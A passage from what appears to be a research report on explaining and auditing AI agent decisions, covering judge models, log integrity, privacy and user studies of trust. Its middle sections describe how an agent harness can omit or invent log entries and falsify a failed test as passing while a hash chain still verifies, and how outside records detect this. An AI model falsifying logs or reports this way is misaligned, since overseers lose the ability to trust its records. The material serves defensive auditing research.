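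Arunkumar V found that how well a model judges explanations can depend on the question it is asked. Three judge models saw the case, the rules and an explanation. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the scores were a poor guide to whether the explanation would help anyone. They did better when asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request allowed. With that question, GPT-6 Luna ranked an explanation that gives recourse above one that doesn't 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92% and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A company would therefore have to test its judge before relying on it.

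Zhao and colleagues had less success when they tested 17 existing evaluators on telling complete justifications from incomplete ones among correct answers. The best evaluator ordered 57.69% of such pairs correctly, and a model they trained for the task reached only 69.24%. The two sets of results are reasonably consistent, because the rules determine the effect of changing two facts, whereas completeness is vague unless the judge has a list of what the justification should contain.

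Narrow instructions can also keep a judge to the evidence. *Loyal Agents* (2026) instructs its judge to grade each stated reason separately, using only the evidence that reason cites. The prompt lists persuasive material separately from objective evidence and tells the judge not to assess the decision itself. A judge of the held payment could likewise treat F8, the agent's remark, as persuasive material, so that citing it would never count as support for a claim about fraud.

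A judge's reasons for its grades also need checking. Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, altered the explanations that model-based evaluators gave for their scores and checked whether the scores changed. Several popular evaluators did not consistently give faithful explanations of their scores. An auditor should treat "the judge approved this because every reason has a source" as another stated rationale that needs checking.

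For decisions by a rule-based controller, a company can often do without a judge and replay the decision with the cited facts changed.

### Templates, constrained writing and later checks

None of these studies compares all the ways of producing an explanation on the same decision records, so any ranking involves some judgement. The methods do fail in different places:

| Method | Added reasons | Dropped reasons | Distorted reasons |
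|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Only if someone writes them into a template | If no template covers the rule | If a template or mapping is wrong, and then in every text |
| A model writes from approved facts only | Less likely, but still possible | Possible; software can look for each required reason | Possible, especially when a fact is surprising |
| A model writes freely and a checker follows | Likely at first; the checker finds the kinds it looks for | Easy to miss without a list of required reasons | Depends on how well the checker reads the text |

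Fixed templates, such as Huynh and colleagues' sentence plans, have predictable errors. A wrong template produces the same wrong sentence every time it is used, so one correction fixes it everywhere. Language models make scattered errors that are harder to find. If a company produces 2,000 explanations a month with a model and 1% are wrong, 20 readers will get a false or incomplete reason, and the company won't know which readers they are.

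One way to repair free text is to delete doubtful claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that splits a model's answer into separate claims, scores each against the retrieved documents, and filters them by a threshold set in advance on labelled examples. Claims in those examples are labelled supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or false, and only "supported" counts in a claim's favour. The score for a new claim, however, depends on how similar its wording is to documents that resemble the question. Similar wording is a poor test for reasons. For example, "The controller held the payment because it was above $50,000" closely resembles the record's entry for PAY-9, which shows the opposite.

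Even a perfect filter can only remove text. Deleting the claims about fraud and cash flow from the invented summary would raise support from 67% to 100% but leave coverage at 33%. The reader would learn that the controller held a payment and that the supplier's bank details had changed two days earlier. An operator would probably assume the change itself was the reason for the hold and see no need to ask for confirmation.

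For a controller with a few dozen stable rules, templates will probably remain the safest source of the reasons themselves.

A model is more useful for questions that have no template, such as why this payment stopped when last month's went through. It should work from the approved facts, the text of the rules and a complete list of decisive reasons, and software can reject any answer that omits one of those reasons. Results from He and Martens suggest that two revisions are usually enough, so if the text still fails after that, the system can send the template's sentence instead: "PAY-7 requires independent confirmation of changed bank details, and none was on file."

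## Whether the record holds enough to answer

A summary can match its record and still not answer the reader's question. The record of the held payment has no due date, no chain of delegation and no evidence of why the agent proposed the payment, and under the rule against invented reasons, a writer may not fill those gaps. Whether a company can answer a question therefore depends on its earlier decisions about what to log, who writes the log and who may read it.

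### Turning a statement into a claim that someone can check

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* starts from the things companies say about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check such a statement only if four things are fixed in advance:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them
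- the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log, but a claim about the agent's emails can be made specific enough. In the paper's example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Policy P-7 requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant has to name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person has to approve it before the email goes out. The claim then becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of P-7.

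This is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve documents for one recipient as a batch. A firm that advertises the original statement should not cite an audit of this narrower one as proof.

There are three possible verdicts. The claim is **supported** if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each email complied. It is **contradicted** if the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the period. Otherwise the claim is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

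### A month of emails

The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each write a log. The paper works through five states of the evidence:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| Email tx-19: the server logged an approved grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same attachment | This email met P-7 |
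| Email tx-23: a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window and the gateway delivered it to a press address, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three | Undecidable for the fourth, because someone else may have used the account |

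Neither tx-23 nor tx-31 has a grant. The server's log for tx-23 is complete, so we can conclude that the server never issued one. The log for tx-31 is missing, and a grant may have been lost with it.

An explanation must claim only what the record supports. Here the record supports "The agent sent tx-23 without a grant from the authorisation server", but not "The agent sent tx-23 without the user's consent", because the user may well have meant to send it.

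The case is invented for teaching, and the method has not yet had a practical test.

### Three conditions for a supported claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that, under its assumptions, a reliable method can find a claim supported only if the evidence meets three conditions wherever they apply.

Coverage requires a source other than the agent's own log that can reveal an action the log leaves out. Suppose the log shows that the agent sent two emails in March, both with grants. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out. Someone who reads only the log therefore can't tell whether every email had a grant. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

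If the policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment, an independent record must show approval of those specific details. An agent's own note that "the user confirmed" isn't enough, because the agent could have written it without any approval. Some logging standards don't require enough detail to show what was approved. AIMS, a draft on agent identity at the IETF, an internet standards body, includes the requested action among its minimum audit fields but not details such as the recipient. A payment log with only those fields would show that the agent asked to pay an invoice, but not how much or to which account.

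**Completeness as well as integrity.** Proof that nobody has changed a log's entries is not proof that the log has all of them.

Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. A single email without a grant disproves the March claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email, including any that nobody logged. Even perfect records would not show what the approver understood when approving.

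For the payment system, a company might claim that no payment in November went to changed bank details without a confirmation. The controller's log can't support this claim alone. The bank's statement can show any payments missing from the log, because every payment has to pass through the bank and neither the agent nor the controller writes the statement.

### What a seal on the log protects

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it:

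hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

If someone edits entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside party needs to keep a copy of a recent hash for comparison. A digital signature adds evidence of who signed the entries. Neither technique shows whether an entry was true when the system wrote it, or whether the system recorded everything that happened.

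Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify a false log as intact. They added a hash chain to one harness, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log, and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified all 28 logs as intact.

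They also examined 16 widely available agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. The best three kept a log that the framework could only add to, but the framework still wrote every entry.

Logs can also lose information without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a popular harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Every entry in those logs could be true, and a reader couldn't tell from them that anything was missing. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were from SWE-agent.

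Careful reading doesn't solve this. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Using the logs, the same models correctly named the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence had independent support. An explanation can therefore be right about what happened while exaggerating how well anyone has checked it.

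### A record from someone else

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log, written outside the harness. Every agent has to call its model and act on its surroundings, so their system recorded traffic at both points and compared it with the harness's log. Anything found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

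On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. An earlier trial found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions chosen beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because the final output of a run never goes back to the model. A company would need to learn how its own harness normally behaves before relying on such alarms. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

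Recording at both points matters because a harness can give false information to the model as well as to the log. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to either one. The outside record of the model's messages therefore contained the false result, but the record of the test program's exit code revealed the failure every time.

Other designs partly address whether the record is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their recorder, which protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all. In *HANSARD* (2026), outside witnesses number the events on each channel they watch, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbers. Events missing from channels that no witness watches still go undetected.

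Who writes the record also matters for individual facts. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) proposes that each fact should come from the party that could not lie about it without being detected. In the payment system, the agent should never record which version of PAY-7 applied. The controller can get that from its own policy store.

### One event at several levels

Explanations drawn from the same complete log can still fail to fit together. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, which reviews 90 studies, finds many ways to organise a run as single events, meaningful steps or a graph of causes and dependencies, but few explicit links between these views. Many tools connect a step or a graph to the original log, but not to the other views of the same moment.

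Explaining one decision to four audiences becomes a practical problem when the record doesn't show which entries concern the same payment. Suppose the accounts agent proposes invoice INV-3318 at 09:14, 09:20 and 09:31, and the controller holds it each time. The engineer sees three tool calls and the auditor sees three decisions, but the executive should hear about one held payment of $48,200. A summary that adds up the holds will report $144,600. Each entry is correct, but the total counts the same payment three times.

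The survey recommends links that work in both directions. Downward links let the executive go from "one payment held" to the three decisions. If an engineer discovers that the confirmation log was out of date at 09:14:06, upward links let the company find every summary that relied on it.

The survey also recommends labelling what a system observed, what it summarised and what it inferred. "The agent proposed the payment three times" comes from the log. "The agent kept trying because it misread the hold as an error" is an inference and should keep that label in all four versions.

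### How much to keep

According to the survey, agent logs record reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs, outputs and times. Later analysis cannot faithfully recover what a log left out, which is a good reason to log in detail.

International guidance is similar. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a consensus on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore, with a companion report on managing agents. Under its auditability principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. A separate principle, legibility, concerns whether people can understand them.

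The guidance asks developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The logged reasoning should include plans the agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. Developers should also let users inspect what an agent did for them. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs, make tampering evident and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

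The list is sensible, but it leaves the logging mostly to the organisations an auditor would be checking, so a second writer is still worth having. A company that also logs the agent's reasoning should label it as the agent's own account.

Extensive logging can put the privacy of the people in the logs at risk. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that using agents can spread personal data across more organisations and systems. According to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*, the authority accepts that logs help with audits but worries about "hyper-surveillance" of users and misuse by authorised staff. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* reports that the authority recommends limiting logs, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting retention periods.

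One way to find a reasonable minimum is to remove fields and see which questions can no longer be answered, a research method the survey suggests. For the held payment, removing the rule versions would weaken only the auditor's and engineer's accounts. Removing the inputs would prevent everyone from seeing that the confirmation was missing. Without the agent's remark about fraud, the auditor's account would lose one line and the engineer would lose a clue. That remark is also an untested accusation about a named business, so a company might reasonably keep it for 90 days but keep the rule results for years.

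### Proving what happened without storing everything

Tamper-evident logs make deletion awkward because removing an entry breaks the chain. Oswal describes the problem for an agent that sends email. To decide whether the agent may write to someone outside the company, the controller needs only the domain of the address, not the person's name, the subject or the message. If the log stores those details, they may stay there for years. But if the system blacks them out before writing the entry, an auditor can't tell what it removed.

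Oswal's solution is to treat each field separately. The number of attachments goes into the log unchanged, the recipient's address becomes a domain, and the text of the message never leaves the customer's own system. A payee becomes a yes or no answer to whether the company has approved that payee. Before any of this, the system calculates a hash of the full details:

digest = SHA-256(all parameters, in a standard format)

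An auditor who later obtains the original email can repeat the calculation and confirm that the result matches. The company can also change which fields it discloses without invalidating old entries.

The auditor still has to trust the customer to calculate the digest honestly, because only the customer's system has the full details. So far the design has run only in a few private pilots, and an early version of one filter let through the identifier it was supposed to remove.

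A hash doesn't make data anonymous either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the EU's data protection board, treat a hash of personal data as personal data and recommend adding a secret key or a long random value, kept elsewhere. Oswal's formula has neither, so an outsider who knew everything about a payment except which of 3,000 suppliers received it could calculate the hash for each supplier and find the match. A secret key would prevent this, and deleting the key later would normally make the hash useless.

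The EDPB wrote mainly about blockchains that several organisations share, but it notes that its safeguards may help with any blockchain that holds personal data. It expects organisations to limit access to what each purpose requires, to erase data when the purpose and any compulsory retention period have ended, and not to claim that the technology makes erasure impossible. These basic demands also fit a company's own log.

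*aiAuthZ* (2026) shows how to erase a record's content without breaking the hash chain. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted details, marks the row as redacted and logs the redaction in a new entry. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover a digest of the details, not the encrypted text. In the EDPB's view, the surviving digest may itself be personal data.

Erasure also limits what a company can explain. Eight years later, an auditor might be able to confirm that the controller held a payment but not recompute the decision. The four versions are also copies, so if the company erases the supplier's account number from the log, the number can still remain in an operator's inbox.

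No design has solved all of these problems. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends references, hashes and redaction markers instead of raw content, but acknowledges that it has not fully solved confidentiality.

### What each reader may see

Access should follow the question that each reader has to answer. For the held payment, a reasonable division would be:

| Reader | Sees | Does not normally see |
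|---|---|---|
| Executive | The outcome, the amount, the supplier and the rule | Account details and the agent's messages |
| Operator | The invoice, the last four digits of the account and the next step | Other suppliers' records |
| Auditor | Every field of the decisions under review, and the independent logs | Decisions outside the audit |
| Engineer | Versions, rule results and the trace, with names and account numbers masked | The masked values, unless the fault depends on them |
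| Supplier | The hold and the missing confirmation | Internal controls and other companies' data |

The auditor sees the most of each decision but doesn't need the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event, so a company can disclose some events and keep the rest private. The engineer needs less personal data than people tend to assume, because a fault in PAY-7 looks the same whether the supplier is S-206 or S-999.

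The agent's remark about fraud is the hardest field to place, because a supplier might sue over it. The company may not always be able to keep the remark from the supplier, because rights of access, correction and erasure can extend to agents' logs, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Companies should assume that the people their agents write about may read those logs.

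### Saying that something is missing

A field may be blank because the controller never recorded the value, or because the company masked it, lost it or erased it on schedule. Each cause calls for a different response. An operator who lacks permission to see a masked value can ask a manager, but no one can retrieve a value that the controller never stored. The explanation should therefore give the reason instead of leaving the field empty, for example, "The company erased the account number on 12 November 2033 under its retention policy."

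When an exact value is confidential, a less precise one is often enough. For example, the record can describe a backup as "less than 90 days old" and still include the fact the rule checked, whereas "a recent backup" would be too vague.

Withholding a reason is riskier than withholding a value. Take the $52,000 version of the invoice, which PAY-9 would also stop for lack of a second approver. The company doesn't want to reveal its approval limits to suppliers, and writes:

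> We have held your payment because we have no confirmation of your new bank details.

Every word is true, but the supplier will confirm the details and then wonder why the money still hasn't arrived. A better version protects the limit without misleading anyone:

> We have held your payment, partly because we have no confirmation of your new bank details. We also have an internal reason, which we cannot describe here and which you do not need to act on.

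Even a notice that a reason was withheld can reveal too much. If a company writes "we have withheld one reason" only when it suspects fraud, fraudsters will soon learn what the sentence means. The company could reveal less by using the same sentence for every kind of confidential reason, including routine ones like approval limits. It shouldn't use the sentence when it has withheld nothing, because the sentence would then be false.

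## Whether each reader understands and judges better

A company could accurately explain every decision in four versions, one for each audience, and its readers might still make the same mistakes. People may like and trust an explanation more when it is written for them, but still be no better at telling a good decision from a bad one.

Trust and judgement therefore need separate measures. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or how well they think they understand it, or they can set tasks that have right answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two measures of the second kind for people who decide with advice from an AI system:

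- agreement, which is how often a person accepts the AI's answer when it is right
- recovery, which is how often a person rejects the AI's answer and finds the right one when the AI is wrong.

If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the person's accuracy is

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system, or leaving a decision to it when that is inappropriate. Someone who accepts all of the system's output has perfect agreement and no recovery. An explanation that makes people accept more output, whether or not it is correct, will raise agreement and lower recovery. This will look like an improvement if the researchers only ask about trust.

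### Finding the fault in a long run

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested several levels of explanation drawn from one log. The MUSE program follows a data-analysis agent and presents each stage of its work at five levels: a title, a short summary, a list of sub-steps, the detailed actions (such as files created and settings chosen), and the raw trace. Users move between the levels with a slider.

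Fifteen people had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as getting the agent to predict which customers would cancel a subscription. Five saw raw logs, five used MUSE, and five used a version of DiLLS, an earlier design with three layers of summary.

| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
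| The same, for people without expertise in agents | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Warnings fixed, on average | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

MUSE users were 35% faster than people with raw logs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). They were also 9% faster than DiLLS users, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.875). Among the people using raw logs, the two with expertise in agents completed all four of their tasks, while the other three completed one of their six. Supporters of fitting the level of explanation to the reader would expect this result, but it depends on three people.

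The study also can't isolate the effect of the five levels, because DiLLS and MUSE both had layers and warnings that the raw logs lacked. MUSE added tools for checking results and repairing steps, which probably explain why its users fixed more warnings. Participants could choose their own level, so the study can't show whether a company would choose well for them.

MUSE users rated the workflow easier to understand than DiLLS users did and reported far more trust in the system, but both groups completed nine tasks out of ten.

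Longer runs are harder to review. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied researchers who leave an agent to work for hours and come back to papers, hypotheses and experiments. A log lists events in order, but these readers usually have other questions. To compare two findings, they have to move between distant entries and remember the details. Directions the agent abandoned don't appear in the final results, so a reader has to search the log for them without knowing they exist. One researcher discovered only by accident that an agent had set a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000.

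Atlas shows the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. Both included the full transcript, so the researchers could find the abandoned directions in either. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and reported workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it. People can evidently feel lost in a complete record if its layout doesn't suit their question.

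Whether Atlas helps people catch more mistakes is unknown. Suh and colleagues measured perceptions and state that their results don't establish better verification. They report one promising case from a later trial of about a week. A user had understood from a chat summary that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) is a similar aid for workflows in which several agents pass work to one another. It turns the log into a flowchart, and a language model grades each agent's output so users can see where things went wrong. Eight people from the researchers' own organisation tried to improve two deliberately poor workflows. They rated XAGEN above raw logs combined with a commercial dashboard for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. Wang and colleagues left measuring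 the time taken to find errors and the accuracy of corrections to future work.

Participants sometimes copied the grader's reasons into their new instructions for the agents, and one thought its feedback was sometimes more thorough than their own. Copying saves effort when the grader is right, but it also carries any mistake the grader makes into the next run.

### The reasons people prefer

Preferences are easier to study than judgement, and they give some guidance on what to include. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket although they usually walk or cycle home. The explanations drew on four kinds of reason:

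| Kind of reason | Example | Effect on the odds that people preferred the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing (a preference between options) | The bus is fastest, and speed matters most to you | About 11 times higher |
| Belief | No bicycle was available | About 2.3 times higher |
| Desire | I wanted to let you catch the bus | About 1.7 times higher |
| Link between steps | You needed a ticket to take the bus | About 69% lower |

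People most liked the explanation that combined beliefs with a valuing. Only the longest of the five explanations contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko found no general preference for short explanations and advise against the earlier practice of explaining a decision with a single belief or desire.

These preferences are awkward for a company explaining a rule-based controller, which doesn't prefer one option to another. Saying that it "put safety before speed" might please readers, but the reason would be invented. The closest accurate substitute is the written purpose of PAY-7.

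Miller's review found that people also tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tested answers to such questions on 104 people, who read about a search-and-rescue drone and a robot making pancakes. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But when participants later saw both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios, preferred the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

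In one scenario where the full version did better, the contrastive answer explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true of both methods. The paper suggests that readers may never have considered tossing, in which case the answer addressed a question they didn't have. A company can avoid this by letting readers choose the comparison. For the held payment, an executive could select "Why not paid?" or "Why not refused?"

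Neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received no explanation. The paper suggests this may be because long or complex explanations can reduce confidence.

The paper treats both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate here. But without scenarios in which the robot or drone behaved badly, the study can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a bad decision.

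### Explanations with no content

An explanation can also raise trust without telling the reader anything. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues at a library copying machine. When someone with a few pages to copy asked to go first and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed. When the person gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed.

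Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The last group saw real explanations based on calories and nutritional values, along with the app's certainty level.

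Nobody who got no explanation chose the salad, but four out of ten people did in each of the groups given an empty or a real explanation. Trust ratings were also similar for the empty and real explanations, and mostly higher than with none. With ten people in each group, the researchers only described the results and did not test them statistically.

Other work suggests that bad explanations can backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest with the help of an AI's predictions. Some were given "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had little connection to how the AI worked. These people were less likely to follow the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that participants underestimated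 an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. People seem to judge a system partly by how its explanations look, which can lead them to trust it too much or too little.

"The controller held the payment by policy" is an empty explanation, like those in the diet app. If a company compares its new summaries with no summary, it may measure only the effect of having some text on the screen. Eiband and colleagues recommend using an empty explanation as a second baseline, which would take little work to add.

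### How far to simplify

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested what people understood from explanations. They gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. The explanations varied in soundness, which is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements the person made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones.

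Three of the four highest scores came from people who received the soundest and most complete explanations. The researchers had expected moderately sound and moderately complete explanations to work best, as a compromise between detail and simplicity, but most people who received these scored near the bottom. Explanations that were very sound but incomplete produced some of the worst scores.

The least sound version replaced the recommender's 100 decision trees with a single feature, such as loudness. Some readers noticed that one feature couldn't fully explain the recommendations, and the three lowest trust scores came from this group. Their distrust was justified, although they also wrongly rated the explanations as incomplete.

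A version of PAY-7 that leaves out the confirmation carries the same risk, because an operator who sees a payment go through after the bank details changed may stop believing the explanations.

The study could also be used to argue against the executive's summary, which is sound but leaves out a lot. I would not rely much on the comparison, because participants had to learn how a whole recommender worked, in sessions of up to two hours, while an executive needs to understand one decision in perhaps 30 seconds. Each group in the study also had only four or five people.

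### Following wrong advice

Language models can easily produce persuasive writing, and larger experiments have tested how it affects decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time on these cases. Some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

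The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their minds each time.

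| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy without raising their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A company that surveyed its executives after introducing written summaries might see only the rise in confidence.

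Explanations worked much better for verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, and divided 80 people into four groups:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
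| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the AI's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They did better because they accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones (0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%), though this means they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

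On the visual puzzles, by contrast, people who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the type of task may not be the only reason their results differ.

One likely reason for the contrast is that a logic question gives readers everything they need to check the argument, while a written description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the advice.

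If that is right, an auditor who can open the confirmation log is in a similar position to someone solving a logic question. An executive who reads only a fluent paragraph, even one well suited to executives, has little chance of catching a mistake. Links to the record would help only if executives use them, so a company should count how often they do.

### An experiment with four kinds of reader

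None of these studies gives executives, operators, auditors and engineers different accounts of the same event, or compares an account written for one role with an account written for another. A company needs that comparison before paying for four versions.

A suitable experiment would recruit people who do these jobs and show each person a dozen recorded decisions. One group would get the version written for their role, another would get the same summary for every role, and a third would get an empty explanation such as "held by policy". Everyone would have the same access to the underlying record, as in the Atlas study, so that any difference came from the presentation.

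Half of the cases would contain a planted fault. Each role would also need its own question with a right answer, because an executive and an engineer don't have to know the same things. For decisions like the held payment, the questions might be:

| Reader | Question | Right answer in the sound case | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Does this decision give us grounds to drop the supplier? | No | The summary gives suspicion of fraud as the reason |
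| Operator | What has to happen before we can try the payment again? | Someone confirms the new account and files the confirmation | The explanation omits a missing second approver |
| Auditor | Did the controller apply the rule in force? | Yes | The controller used an old version of PAY-7 |
| Engineer | Did the controller have the correct inputs? | Yes | The confirmation log was out of date when the controller read it |

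The main result for each role would be

benefit of fitting = share correct with own version − share correct with common summary

The researchers should calculate the benefit separately for sound and faulty cases. If participants do better only on the sound cases, the fitted versions may just make them more willing to accept what they read. Participants would also rate their trust and confidence, but those ratings would not count towards the benefit.

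Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the studies of agent logs. Suppose fitting raises the share of correct answers from 70% to 85%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of people needed for each version, if each answers one question, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.15² ≈ 118

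Comparing two versions across four roles would take 944 people, including 236 auditors. Asking each person about a dozen decisions would reduce that number, though not by a factor of twelve, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Auditors and executives are expensive to recruit, so a company could start with its own operators and past decisions whose right answers it already knows.

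## What the law requires of stated reasons

The supplier whose payment was held probably has no statutory right to an explanation, because it is a company and its dealings with the payer rest on a contract. But the law may require the reason given in a letter to be the actual reason for the decision if an agent refuses someone a loan, makes a fully automated decision about a person in the EU, or works for a government agency.

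### Refused credit in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected credit applicant has a right to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or policies, or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. A letter saying only that "the controller refused the loan by policy" would therefore be unlawful.

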